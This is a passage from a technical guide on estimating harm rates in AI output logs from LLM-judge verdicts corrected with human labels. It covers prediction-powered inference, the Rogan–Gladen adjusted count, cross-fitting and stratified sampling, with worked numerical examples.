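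In an audit, most outputs have no human label, but the auditor decided which ones would be labelled. Kim points out that the second model is therefore correct by design, so the estimate stays unbiased however wrong the judge is. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that when the labelling probabilities are unknown and depend on the outputs, AIPW generally loses its exact unbiasedness and keeps only a large-sample guarantee, which requires at least one of the two models to be correct.

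### When a whole stratum has the same verdict

In the example log, each stratum is either entirely flagged or entirely unflagged. Let $c$ be the common verdict in a stratum. The judge's average over the stratum is $c$, and so is its average over any sample from the stratum. The stratum's corrected estimate is

$$\bar f_h + \bar e_{s_h} = c + (\bar y_{s_h} - c) = \bar y_{s_h},$$

which is just the average human label. If 75 of 250 labelled outputs from the flagged part of topic B are harmful, the judge's average is 100% and the average residual is −70%. The estimate is 30%, the same as if the auditor had never used the verdicts in the calculation.

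Adding up the strata, weighted by their shares of the log, gives the *stratified human mean*:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\bar y_{s_h}.$$

Changing the judge's weight $\lambda$ does not change the estimate, because the adjustment $\lambda(\bar f_h - \bar f_{s_h})$ is zero for any $\lambda$. The same follows from the formula in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), where each stratum has its own weight.

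The verdicts still improve the estimate, but only by defining the strata. Suppose the auditor divides the example log into flagged and unflagged outputs, ignoring topic, and draws labels in proportion to the size of each group, 60 from the flagged outputs and 940 from the unflagged ones. The variance of the labels is 0.232 among flagged outputs and 0.0073 among unflagged ones. Their weighted average is 0.0208, which gives a standard error of 0.456 points. A simple random sample with the best weight has the same standard error, because both methods remove the same part of the variance.

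If the auditor draws one sample from the whole log and uses the regression slope from that sample as the weight, the estimate also equals the stratified human mean, with flagged and unflagged outputs as the strata. In the sample above, 40 of 62 flagged outputs and 7 of 938 unflagged outputs are harmful. Weighting those shares by 6% and 94% gives 4.57%, as before. Survey statisticians call this *post-stratification*, because the auditor divides the sample into strata after drawing it.

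If the judge gives scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, a correction based on the scores can further reduce the estimate's variance, because scores can differ within a stratum. Among unflagged outputs, for example, some might score 0.05 and others 0.40. Liu and colleagues found that this correction helps more when the strata are coarse. When the strata are narrow score bands, scores vary little within each one, so the correction has less effect.

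### Fitting the correction to the audit's own labels

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that every $f_i$ was fixed before the sample was drawn. This assumption fails if someone uses the audit labels to improve the judge and then uses the same labels to correct its count.

In an extreme case, someone adds the 1,000 audited outputs and their labels to the judge's instructions, and the judge then repeats those labels perfectly but grades everything else as before. In the sample above, this removes a net 15 flags, so the judge's rate falls from 6.000% to 5.985%. All 1,000 residuals are zero, so the correction is also zero. The auditor would report 5.985% with a standard error of zero, although the true rate is 4.49%.

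Milder reuse has milder effects. An, Dagdoug and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data*, give the exact bias when the predictions $\hat m_i$ depend on the sample:

$$\text{bias} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{I_i}{\pi_i},\,\hat m_i\right).$$

The covariance is zero if drawing an output does not change the model's prediction for it. But flexible models often adapt to the outputs they were fitted on, which makes their residuals on those outputs, and therefore the reported standard error, too small.

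*Cross-fitting* avoids this problem. The auditor randomly divides the log into parts called folds. For each fold, the auditor fits a model using only labels from the other folds, uses it to predict the labels in the fold left out, and calculates the residuals there. The model is fixed in advance relative to that fold, so the verdicts cancel as in the original proof. The auditor then combines the results from all the folds. An and colleagues stress that any choice of settings or variables that depends on the labels must also leave out the fold being predicted.

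Dagdoug and Haziza show that cross-fitting with weights based on the original inclusion probabilities is exactly unbiased when the auditor selects each output independently. If the auditor instead draws exactly 1,000 outputs, more labels in one fold mean fewer in another, so the weights should depend on how many labels each fold receives. Suppose two folds contain 50,000 outputs each and 480 of the labels fall in the first. Each of those labels should then represent 50,000 / 480, or about 104 outputs, instead of 100. Using 100 usually adds only a small bias. The auditor can also divide the sampled and unsampled outputs separately, so that each fold gets exactly 500 labels.

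Even estimating the single weight $\lambda$ from the sample counts as fitting. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the bias for a version of PPI++ that estimates the covariance from the labels and takes the variance of the predictions as known. For a yes-or-no verdict their formula becomes

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\lambda^*(2p-1)}{n},$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs flagged. In the example log this is −0.06 percentage points with 1,000 labels, which is small beside a standard error of 0.456. With 100 labels it is −0.55 points, about an eighth of the true rate. Post-stratification avoids this bias as long as the sample contains both flagged and unflagged outputs. So does choosing the weight from one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, and then swapping the halves.

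Mani and colleagues also reject a claim in the original PPI++ paper that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". The claim holds only for large samples, because estimating the weight adds variance. If labels and predictions are normally distributed, cross-fitted PPI++ improves on human labels alone only when the correlation between labels and predictions exceeds $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, which is 0.21 for 50 labels and 0.04 for 1,000. Harm labels are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are rough guides. The example judge's correlation of 0.72 is far above both.

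### Audits that skip part of the log

Every output must have a known, positive chance of selection. An audit of flagged outputs alone gives unflagged outputs no chance, so it would estimate the example log's rate at only 3.80%.

Other gaps are easier to overlook. Dagdoug and Haziza mention *cut-off sampling*, in which the investigator deliberately excludes units beyond some threshold, and *undercoverage*, in which the list used for sampling omits part of the population. An auditor might exclude outputs with very low harm scores to save labels, or sample from an export that omits conversations users deleted.

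An auditor who skips a stratum can still report limits on the harm rate. Suppose nobody labels the unflagged part of topic A, which makes up 76% of the log. The other strata contribute 4.34 percentage points to the harm rate, so without further assumptions the total could be anywhere from 4.34% to 80.34%. Even a small random sample from the skipped part would greatly narrow this range, so a stratum that looks safe should still get some labels.

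*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends reporting such ranges when human labels do not cover part of an AI agent's records. In one of its simulated examples, labels could not correct the judge on a fifth of the records. The resulting range, 44.5% to 64.5%, contained the agent's true success rate of 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates on short records to the rest gave an estimate of 43.1%, below the range.

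### Audits without a random draw

Many audits have no known selection probabilities. Kim describes how researchers commonly collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, check that the judge agrees with them often enough, and then rely on the judge alone. Using such a sample to correct the judge is not much safer. If reviewers in the example labelled 1,000 random outputs from topic A because that is the topic they know, the average correction would be −0.81 points and the average estimate 5.19%. Labelling more outputs from topic A would not reveal that the judge errs differently on topic B.

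Outputs that users complained about, cases on which two judges disagreed and examples that a red team found interesting are not a random sample of the log. The auditor can still use them in the estimate by putting them in their own stratum and labeling all of them. Each then has an inclusion probability of 1 and represents only itself, while a random sample of the remaining outputs represents the rest of the log. This works only if the auditor chose these cases before seeing any audit labels.

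Estimating the selection probabilities afterwards is a weaker remedy because it requires knowing what influenced the selection, and errors in the estimates can bias the result. Drawing a random sample takes no extra work once the log exists, so there is little reason to rely on such estimates for a new audit.

### Changes after the draw

The auditor should store one judge verdict per output before the audit begins and use it throughout. Mozer warns that LLM providers often update their models without notice, so one version may grade the labelled outputs and another the rest. Suppose a new version halves the false positives in the example log but misses the same harmful outputs, so it flags 4.90% of outputs. Applying the old version's correction of −1.51 points would give 3.39%, over a point below the true rate.

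The strata can depend on anything known before labelling, including the judge's verdicts and scores. Mozer and colleagues exclude only the human labels. If an auditor draws 250 of the 76,000 unflagged outputs in topic A, each label represents 304 outputs, and one harmful label adds about 0.30 percentage points to the estimate. An auditor surprised by such a label might move the output to a special stratum of ten similar ones, where it would add at most 0.01 points. The auditor would not make that change for a harmless label, so the practice lowers the estimate on average.

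Reviewers also need to label every output drawn. Suppose they skip half of the harmful outputs because the content is distressing, but label all the harmless ones. The average human label would estimate a rate of 2.30%. The difference estimator would give 4.10% on average, which is closer because the judge has still flagged many of the skipped outputs, but still too low. Statistical adjustments for missing labels usually assume that they are *missing at random*, meaning that among outputs with the same known characteristics, harmful ones are no more likely to be missing than harmless ones. That assumption is false here because reviewers skip outputs for being harmful. It is better to pass skipped outputs to another reviewer. If some remain unlabelled, the auditor can calculate the estimate twice, counting them all as harmless and then all as harmful.

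Finally, the weights in the calculation must match how the sample was drawn. If the auditor takes 250 labels from each row of the example log but averages all 1,000 residuals equally, the average correction is −21.7 points, which turns the judge's 6.0% into a harm rate of −15.7%. The mistake is obvious here because a rate can't be negative, but with less uneven sampling it could produce a believable number. The auditor should therefore store each output's inclusion probability at the time of the draw.

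## Correcting with the judge's measured error rates instead

The difference estimator corrects the judge's count using its average error in a random sample of the log. An older approach treats the judge like a medical test. The auditor measures how often the judge flags harmful outputs and how often it flags harmless ones, then uses these rates to estimate the share of harmful outputs from the share flagged. The labelled cases can come from another dataset, but then the result depends on the judge having the same error rates in both.

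### The Rogan–Gladen formula

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, earlier called its sensitivity. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, which is one minus its specificity. In this notation, the earlier formula for the flagged share is $p = \theta\,\text{TPR} + (1-\theta)\,\text{FPR}$. Solving it for the harm rate gives

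$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating a disease's prevalence from screening results. Machine learning researchers call it the *adjusted count*. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that audits LLMs for authoritarian leanings, uses it under that name.

The judge in the example log has a TPR of 0.846 and an FPR of 0.0230. With a flagged share of 6.00%, the formula returns the true rate of 4.49%. An auditor would have to estimate both error rates from labels. In the sample of 1,000 outputs used earlier, the judge flagged 40 of 47 harmful outputs and 22 of 953 harmless ones. With the error rates from that sample, the formula gives 4.46%, close to the difference estimator's 4.5%.

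### Why the result can be unstable

The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called *Youden's J*. It is 0.823 in the example log, so a rise of one percentage point in the harm rate raises the flagged share by 0.823 points. If J were 0.05, the flagged share would rise by only 0.05 points, and the formula would multiply any error in the flagged share by 20. If TPR and FPR were equal, the flagged share would not depend on the harm rate, and the formula would divide by zero.

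When harm is rare, the FPR needs the most care. In the example log, overestimating the FPR by one percentage point lowers the corrected rate by 1.17 points, while overestimating the TPR by one point lowers it by only 0.05 points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much even a low FPR can matter. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same criticism, and corrected the counts with this formula. The judge had an estimated specificity of 96.8%, or an FPR of 3.2%. Among pairs with at least one human reviewer, it labeled only about 5% to 8% as matches. At that FPR, roughly 40% to 60% of those matches would be false positives.

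The formula also fails when there are no flags. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. When the flagged share is zero, the formula can only return zero or a negative number. The gate was not connected to the LLM judge's quality scores, so no correction of its count could have recovered the defect rate.

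Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the result:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of judged outputs, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless labelled cases. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term, which is already tiny for a log of 100,000. A small J inflates all three terms. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this variance, with small adjustments for low counts. They simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of a range of true rates, with 200 labelled cases and a J of 0.6, and their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

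### Precision compared with PPI

If the labels are a random sample from the log, the Rogan–Gladen estimate equals the weighted estimator from the previous section, $\bar y_s + \lambda(\bar f - \bar f_s)$, with $\lambda = 1/J$, where J is measured in the sample. For the example log, this weight is about 1.22, nearly twice the best weight.

| Method | Weight on the judge | Standard error with 1,000 labels |
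|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.655 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.22 | 0.635 points |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 0.536 points |
| Best weight | 0.63 | 0.456 points |

The order of the last three rows holds beyond this log. The best weight is one share minus another, so it cannot exceed 1, while Rogan–Gladen's weight, 1/J, cannot be less than 1. Rogan–Gladen's weight is therefore always at least as far from the best weight as the difference estimator's weight of 1. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that ordinary PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also showed that PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest large-sample variance possible without further assumptions.

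In simulations by Chen and colleagues, each with 2,000 items, the gap was widest for poor judges. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, treated a random tenth of the votes as labelled, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and had close to 90% coverage. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, making them almost useless for a quantity between 0 and 100%.

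Those judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. With the much better judge in the example log, the Rogan–Gladen standard error is only about 1.4 times the one from using the best weight, but it is barely below the one from using human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues calculated when Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%, about 96% when it is 4.49%, as in the example log, and 99% when it is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between models' answers.

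*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) made a similar comparison on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Eight models judged one another's answers, and the paper divided the number of labels needed for a simple random audit by the number needed to calibrate the judge. A ratio above 1 means that using the judge takes fewer labels. On MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model exceeded 1, and the best ratio was 1.45. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its ratio was only 0.25, because a judge that accepts most answers can be accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With the price of running the judge included, each of the six pairs above 1 saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from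 $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

Even these ratios are optimistic. They assume that the auditor can choose how many labelled cases of each kind to use, in the best proportions:

$$m_1 : m_0 = \theta\sqrt{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})} \;:\; (1-\theta)\sqrt{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}.$$

This is Neyman's rule with harmful and harmless outputs as the strata. Lee and colleagues approximate it after a pilot of, for example, ten labels of each kind. For the example log, the best split of 1,000 labels is about 102 harmful outputs and 898 harmless ones, which gives a ratio of 1.14. But people have to read an output to know whether it is harmful, and finding 102 harmful ones by reading at random would take about 2,260 labels. Taking all 102 from the flagged outputs would make the estimated TPR 100%.

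These results apply only to this way of using the verdicts. With the best weight, the same verdicts still roughly halve the number of human labels needed for the example log.

### Using labels from another dataset

The case for Rogan–Gladen is stronger when the labels come from outside the log. The method needs only the judge's error rates on harmful cases and on harmless ones, so a calibration set can be half harmful even if the log is 4% harmful. If an auditor already knew both error rates exactly, and the judge erred independently at those rates, the standard error for the example log would be about 0.06 percentage points with no new labels.

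Lee and colleagues tested this advantage in simulations. They fixed the judge's error rates and the true rate in the evaluated data, and varied the true rate in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but the difference estimator did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes another method, which converts judge scores into expected human ratings. In the paper's own test of this kind of change, Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the new method's reached 14 points in either direction. The paper also reports that Rogan–Gladen was less precise, partly because J was only about 0.44.

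These results depend on TPR and FPR being the same in both datasets. In the example log, they differ by topic. The TPR is 0.955 in topic A and 0.526 in topic B, and the FPR is 0.010 in topic A and 0.074 in topic B. The overall rates are averages that depend on the mix of topics.

Suppose an auditor measures the judge's error rates on the example log and uses them to correct the estimate for a new log, without labelling any of the new outputs. The table shows two ways the new log could differ from the example log. In one, harmful outputs become rarer, but the mix of topics among harmful outputs and among harmless ones stays the same. In the other, topic B grows from 20% to 50% of outputs, but within each topic the harm rate and the judge's behaviour stay the same.

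| | Harm rate falls to 1% | Topic B grows to 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| True rate | 1.00% | 4.95% |
| Judge's rate | 3.13% | 7.50% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old TPR and FPR | 1.00% | 6.31% |
| Judge's rate plus the old average residual | 1.62% | 5.99% |
| Old shares of harmful outputs among flagged and unflagged | 2.69% | 5.43% |

Rogan–Gladen is exactly right after the first change. After the second, all three old corrections are wrong, and Rogan–Gladen is the furthest off. The judge has not changed, but its overall TPR has fallen to 0.708 and its overall FPR has risen to 0.042, and the formula counts the extra false positives from topic B as harmful outputs. A fresh random sample from the new log would give an unbiased estimate after either change.

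Fiedler found a more severe failure on real data when error rates measured on one model were applied to another. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was that Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model estimated that Gemma was 15 points ahead, which had the right sign, but the interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true difference.

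Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the type of prompt or the length of a response may affect the judge's errors. They suggest estimating TPR and FPR separately in each group, correcting each group's rate and combining the results. With separate rates for topics A and B, the formula gives the right answer for any mix of the two. But 1,000 random labels from the example log would include only about 11 harmful outputs from topic B, so the estimate of the judge's TPR on that topic would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. This method also corrects only for differences that the auditor thought to look for.

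The groups cannot be based on the judge's verdicts. In a group where every output is flagged, TPR and FPR are both 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates also distorts the measured error rates unless the labels are weighted. With 250 unweighted labels from each row of the example log, the FPR appears to be about 31%, and the formula gives a harm rate of about −39%.

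A small sample from the new log may not reveal that the old error rates are wrong. After topic B grows to 50%, the formula's estimate is 1.37 points too high. An estimate from 500 new labels, combined with the verdicts at the best weight, would have a standard error of about 0.81 points, so a test at the 5% level would miss this error more than half the time. Fiedler also points out that checking whether error rates are stable requires labels for each model, which uses up part of the promised saving. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does not use a separate audit of 288 items as the correction term in PPI, because that would require assuming, without support, that the judge's errors carry over from one set to the other.

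### Testing whether the harm rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether the harm rate is below a limit, written $\alpha$. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into the share of outputs that the judge would flag if the harm rate were exactly $\alpha$:

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

They then lower this cut-off to allow for random error, including the uncertainty in TPR and FPR, and certify the model only if the judge's rate is below the lowered cut-off. The allowance is meant to keep the chance of certifying a model at or above the limit to 5%.

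For a limit of 5% in the example log, $\alpha'$ is 6.42%. With 1,000 random labels, the allowance lowers the cut-off to about 5.53%. The judge's rate is 6.00%, so the model fails the test even though its true harm rate is 4.49%. If the auditor knew TPR and FPR exactly, the cut-off would be 6.29% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call this loss from having to estimate the error rates the *Oracle Gap*. The auditor would need about 4,900 labels to raise the cut-off to 6.00%. Using PPI with the best weight, the auditor would need about 2,200 labels to bring the corresponding upper limit down to 5%.

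Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern on two datasets of toxic and hateful comments and on SafeRLHF, a set of AI responses with safety labels. Their test beat one based on human labels alone when the judge was good, but PPI usually did better still. A version of their test that used the true error rates beat every practical method.

They accept this loss of power because their method also shows how the judge errs. A developer can use TPR and FPR to see whether the judge misses harmful outputs or raises false alarms, which an average residual of −1.51 points doesn't reveal. The accuracy of these rates depends on the labelled cases used to estimate them. A random sample of 1,000 outputs from the example log contains about 45 harmful ones, so the standard error of the TPR is about 5 points.

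Rare harm also weakens the test's 5% guarantee. Feng and colleagues' theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the numbers of judged outputs, labelled harmful cases and labelled harmless cases grow, although they describe the guarantee as holding for finite samples. They warn that their approximation may be poor when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare.

### Setting bounds on the judge's error rates

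Another method, *maximum likelihood*, estimates the harm rate, TPR and FPR together by choosing the three values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Chen and colleagues showed that in large samples this is equivalent to PPI++ with the best weight. For yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample from the log, the maximum likelihood estimate of the harm rate is the stratified human mean, with flagged and unflagged outputs as strata. This was 4.57% in the sample used earlier.

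*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses *constrained maximum likelihood*, which adds bounds on TPR and FPR. The method uses the human labels to calculate a range for each rate that should contain the true value with 75% probability, and it allows only values within those ranges. In the same sample of 1,000, the TPR would have to lie between about 0.78 and 0.90 and the FPR between about 2% and 3%. The unconstrained values, 0.85 and 2.2%, fall within these ranges, so the bounds would not change the estimate. The bounds matter more when there are few labels and the unconstrained values can stray further.

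On the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, the bounds reduced the mean squared error, which combines variance and bias, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++, roughly the benefit of 10% more labels. Splitting the data into groups by the judge's confidence and setting bounds within each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest competing method. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

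This approach can bias the estimate. The paper's theory covers a simpler case, in which the analyst fixes TPR and FPR at single values. If those values are wrong, collecting more labels does not remove the resulting bias, so with enough labels unconstrained estimation becomes more accurate. When harm is rare, an error in the FPR causes much more bias than an equally large error in the TPR, about 21 times as much at the example log's harm rate.

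The experiments calculated the bounds from the same labels as the estimate, and the theory does not cover this reuse. Bounds from an earlier audit would add new information, but only if the judge's error rates had stayed within them. After topic B grew to half the log, the true TPR of 0.708 and FPR of 4.2% would both fall outside the ranges calculated from the old sample.

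## Dividing the log into strata that follow the judge's errors

Any strata that the auditor defines before labelling give an unbiased estimate, but some give a much more precise one. The most useful boundaries separate outputs on which the judge makes different mistakes. Recent comparisons of safety judges with human labels suggest where to draw these boundaries.

### How safety judges' errors vary

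Two judges can make opposite mistakes on the same outputs. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority of three human labels on 596 model responses from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models. A classifier trained for this task had a *precision* (the share of its flags that were right) of 0.835 and a *recall* (the true positive rate) of 0.974. The other three judges, general-purpose LLMs given a short grading instruction, had precision of 0.81 to 0.94 but recall of only 0.06 to 0.65.

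Gao's counts imply that people found about 45% of the responses harmful. The classifier flagged about 53%, and the three LLMs flagged about 3%, 8% and 36%. The LLMs were small open models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions. Their low recall is therefore a poor guide to how stronger judges would perform.

Better-known models also differ in which error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark of human rights in LLMs, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while another judge did the opposite. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm, but only about 5 when its instructions included examples. Strata that suit one judge may therefore not suit another, or even the same judge with new instructions.

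A single judge's errors also vary by topic. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 responses for four categories of harm and compared their labels with a GPT-5 grader's. People found harm in 2.9% of the 5,000 response-category pairs. The table is calculated from the paper's error counts.

| Category | Flags that were right | Unflagged responses that were harmful | Average residual | Standard deviation of the residuals |
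|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | 27% | 1.6% | −2.4 points | 0.23 |
| Sexual content | 51% | 2.8% | +0.9 points | 0.21 |
| Violence | 15% | 1.1% | −8.5 points | 0.31 |
| Self-harm | 14% | 0.9% | −2.6 points | 0.21 |

The grader's rate was 8.5 points too high for violence and slightly too low for sexual content. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and level of severity, so these figures do not describe ordinary traffic.

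Hu and colleagues also used LLMs to sort the grader's errors by type. Of the 233 safe responses that the grader marked harmful, 143 contained words associated with harm, for example in a refusal or an offer of crisis support. Of the 76 harmful responses that the grader missed, 63 had an educational, medical, fictional or similar framing. Framing might therefore separate the errors better than topic does, but these counts are not enough to tell, because they leave out responses with the same framing that the grader judged correctly.

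### Why one judge can look excellent and useless

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models, using five methods of getting a model to comply with a harmful request. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges were right only slightly more often than chance. One was the HarmBench classifier that agreed with people on 90% of Gao's responses. Its accuracy here ranged from 45%, on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests, to 58%, on Gemma 27B's.

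Much of this gap probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. People labelled only the responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Most of the others were refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them would have used up the budget. This filter removed the easy cases that any judge would get right. Gao, by contrast, used the set on which HarmBench's developers had validated the classifier.

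In the example log, too, the judge is right on 97% of all outputs but only 63% of the flagged ones. The coin-toss result shows that flagged outputs can be very hard to grade, and that the difficulty depends on the model and the kind of prompt, but it does not describe a judge's accuracy on a whole log.

Only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) were harmful according to the human labels. (The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless.) Nearly four in five of the labelled StrongREJECT flags were therefore wrong. The study has no human labels for responses that StrongREJECT passed, so it cannot measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

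Gao recommends multiplying the judge's rate by its precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. For the example log this gives 3.80%, the same as an audit of the flagged outputs alone, because both leave out the harm the judge missed. Gao notes that the correction does not fix low recall.

### Differences between strata and within them

Mozer and colleagues proved a theorem that shows how much precision a given set of strata adds. It also applies to a single average such as the harm rate. Write $\bar e_h$ for the average residual in stratum $h$ and $\bar e$ for the average over the whole log. Apart from small corrections for finite populations, the variance of the difference estimator under simple random sampling, minus its variance under stratified sampling, is

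$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\left(\bar e_h-\bar e\right)^2 \;-\; \sum_h W_h\left(\frac{W_h}{n_h}-\frac{1}{n}\right)S_{e,h}^2.$$

The first sum, the between-strata term, is never negative and is large when the judge's average error differs between strata. A simple random sample might by chance draw too heavily from a stratum where the judge flags too many outputs. Stratified sampling fixes the number drawn from each stratum, which removes this source of error.

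The second sum, the within-strata term, depends on how the auditor divides the labels. Under proportional allocation, $n_h = nW_h$, so the bracket is zero and the whole gain comes from the between-strata term. The bracket is negative for a stratum that receives more than its proportional share of labels and positive for one that receives less. Unequal sampling therefore reduces the variance further if the extra labels go to strata where the residuals vary widely, and increases it if they go to strata where the residuals hardly vary.

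Neyman allocation depends on how much the residuals vary within a stratum, not on the judge's accuracy. Among flagged outputs, the residuals vary most when half the flags are right and not at all when every flag is wrong.

### Strata by topic and by verdict

In the example log, the judge overstates the harmful-output rate by 0.8 percentage points in topic A and 4.3 points in topic B. These errors differ by only 3.5 points because false positives and false negatives partly cancel within each topic. The individual residuals are −1, 0 or +1, so dividing the log by topic leaves almost all of their variation inside the strata.

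Dividing the log by verdict separates the judge's false positives from its false negatives. The residual can only be 0 or −1 for a flagged output and 0 or +1 for an unflagged one. It averages −36.7 points among flagged outputs and +0.7 points among unflagged ones. The table shows the effect of this division with 1,000 labels, proportional allocation and the full correction for the judge's errors.

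| Strata | Share of residual variance between strata | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0.536 points |
| Topic | 0.7% | 0.534 points |
| Verdict | 27% | 0.456 points |
| Topic and verdict | 40% | 0.417 points |

With strata based on both topic and verdict, about 605 labels would be as precise as 1,000 labels without strata.

Once the auditor has split the log by verdict, splitting it by topic also helps, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the flagged outputs. In topic A, 80% of flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 30% in topic B. The harmful shares among unflagged outputs are much closer, at 0.2% and 3%. Using three strata (flagged A, flagged B and everything unflagged) would give a standard error of 0.418 points, almost the same as using all four.

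Part of the gain comes from using the verdicts well, which an auditor can also do after sampling. Stratifying by topic and using the best weight on the judge in each topic (0.80 in A and 0.27 in B) would also give a standard error of about 0.417 points, as would post-stratifying one large random sample by topic and verdict. Stratifying in advance fixes the number of labels in each part of the log. A simple random sample of 1,000 could contain from about 11 to 29 flagged outputs from topic B, while proportional allocation always gives 20.

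Stratifying also lets the auditor depart from proportional allocation, which gives 760 of the 1,000 labels to unflagged outputs in topic A. The residuals there have a standard deviation of only 0.045, compared with 0.46 among flagged outputs in topic B. Moving 100 labels from the unflagged topic A outputs to the flagged topic B outputs would lower the standard error from 0.417 to 0.375 points. Neyman's rule gives the division of labels that minimizes the standard error.

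The GPT-5 grader's errors follow a similar pattern. If each of Hu and colleagues' 5,000 cases counts as one item, dividing them by category removes about 2% of the residual variance under proportional allocation. Dividing them by verdict removes 58%, and dividing them by both removes 59%.

Those percentages overstate the method's benefit because they use the full correction as the baseline, and the full correction works poorly for this grader. Only 23% of the grader's flags were right, so an estimate with the full correction would have more than twice the variance of one from human labels alone. Because the grader is weak, stratifying by its verdict reduces the variance by only 9% compared with human labels alone, and stratifying by both verdict and category reduces it by 13%.

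### Where to put the boundaries

Mozer and colleagues recommend stratifying first by the judge's predictions. High scores tend to be too high and low scores too low, so items with similar scores tend to have similar errors. For essays, they suggest dividing the scores at quartiles or similar points so that the strata are about equal in size.

Equal-sized groups work badly when harm is rare. If the judge in the example log also gave scores, the top quarter would contain all 6,000 flagged outputs and the 19,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs. Even if that quarter also contained every missed harmful output, the stratified human mean would have a standard error of 0.607 points under proportional allocation, compared with 0.456 for two strata divided by verdict. A better first boundary is the score where the judge starts flagging, with more boundaries on either side if the budget allows.

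The judge may return no verdict for some outputs. *UDHRBench* reports that one judge's safety filter blocked it from grading some responses, and that these responses disproportionately violated human rights. Dropping such outputs would lower the estimated harm rate. An auditor can put them in their own stratum and sample it like any other.

After dividing the log by the judge's verdict or score, the auditor can divide it further by topic, prompt type or length. For essays, Mozer and colleagues suggest using length, document type and measures of complexity such as readability. Length may also matter for AI agents. Ameur and colleagues plan to test whether it affects LLM judges' errors on real agent records.

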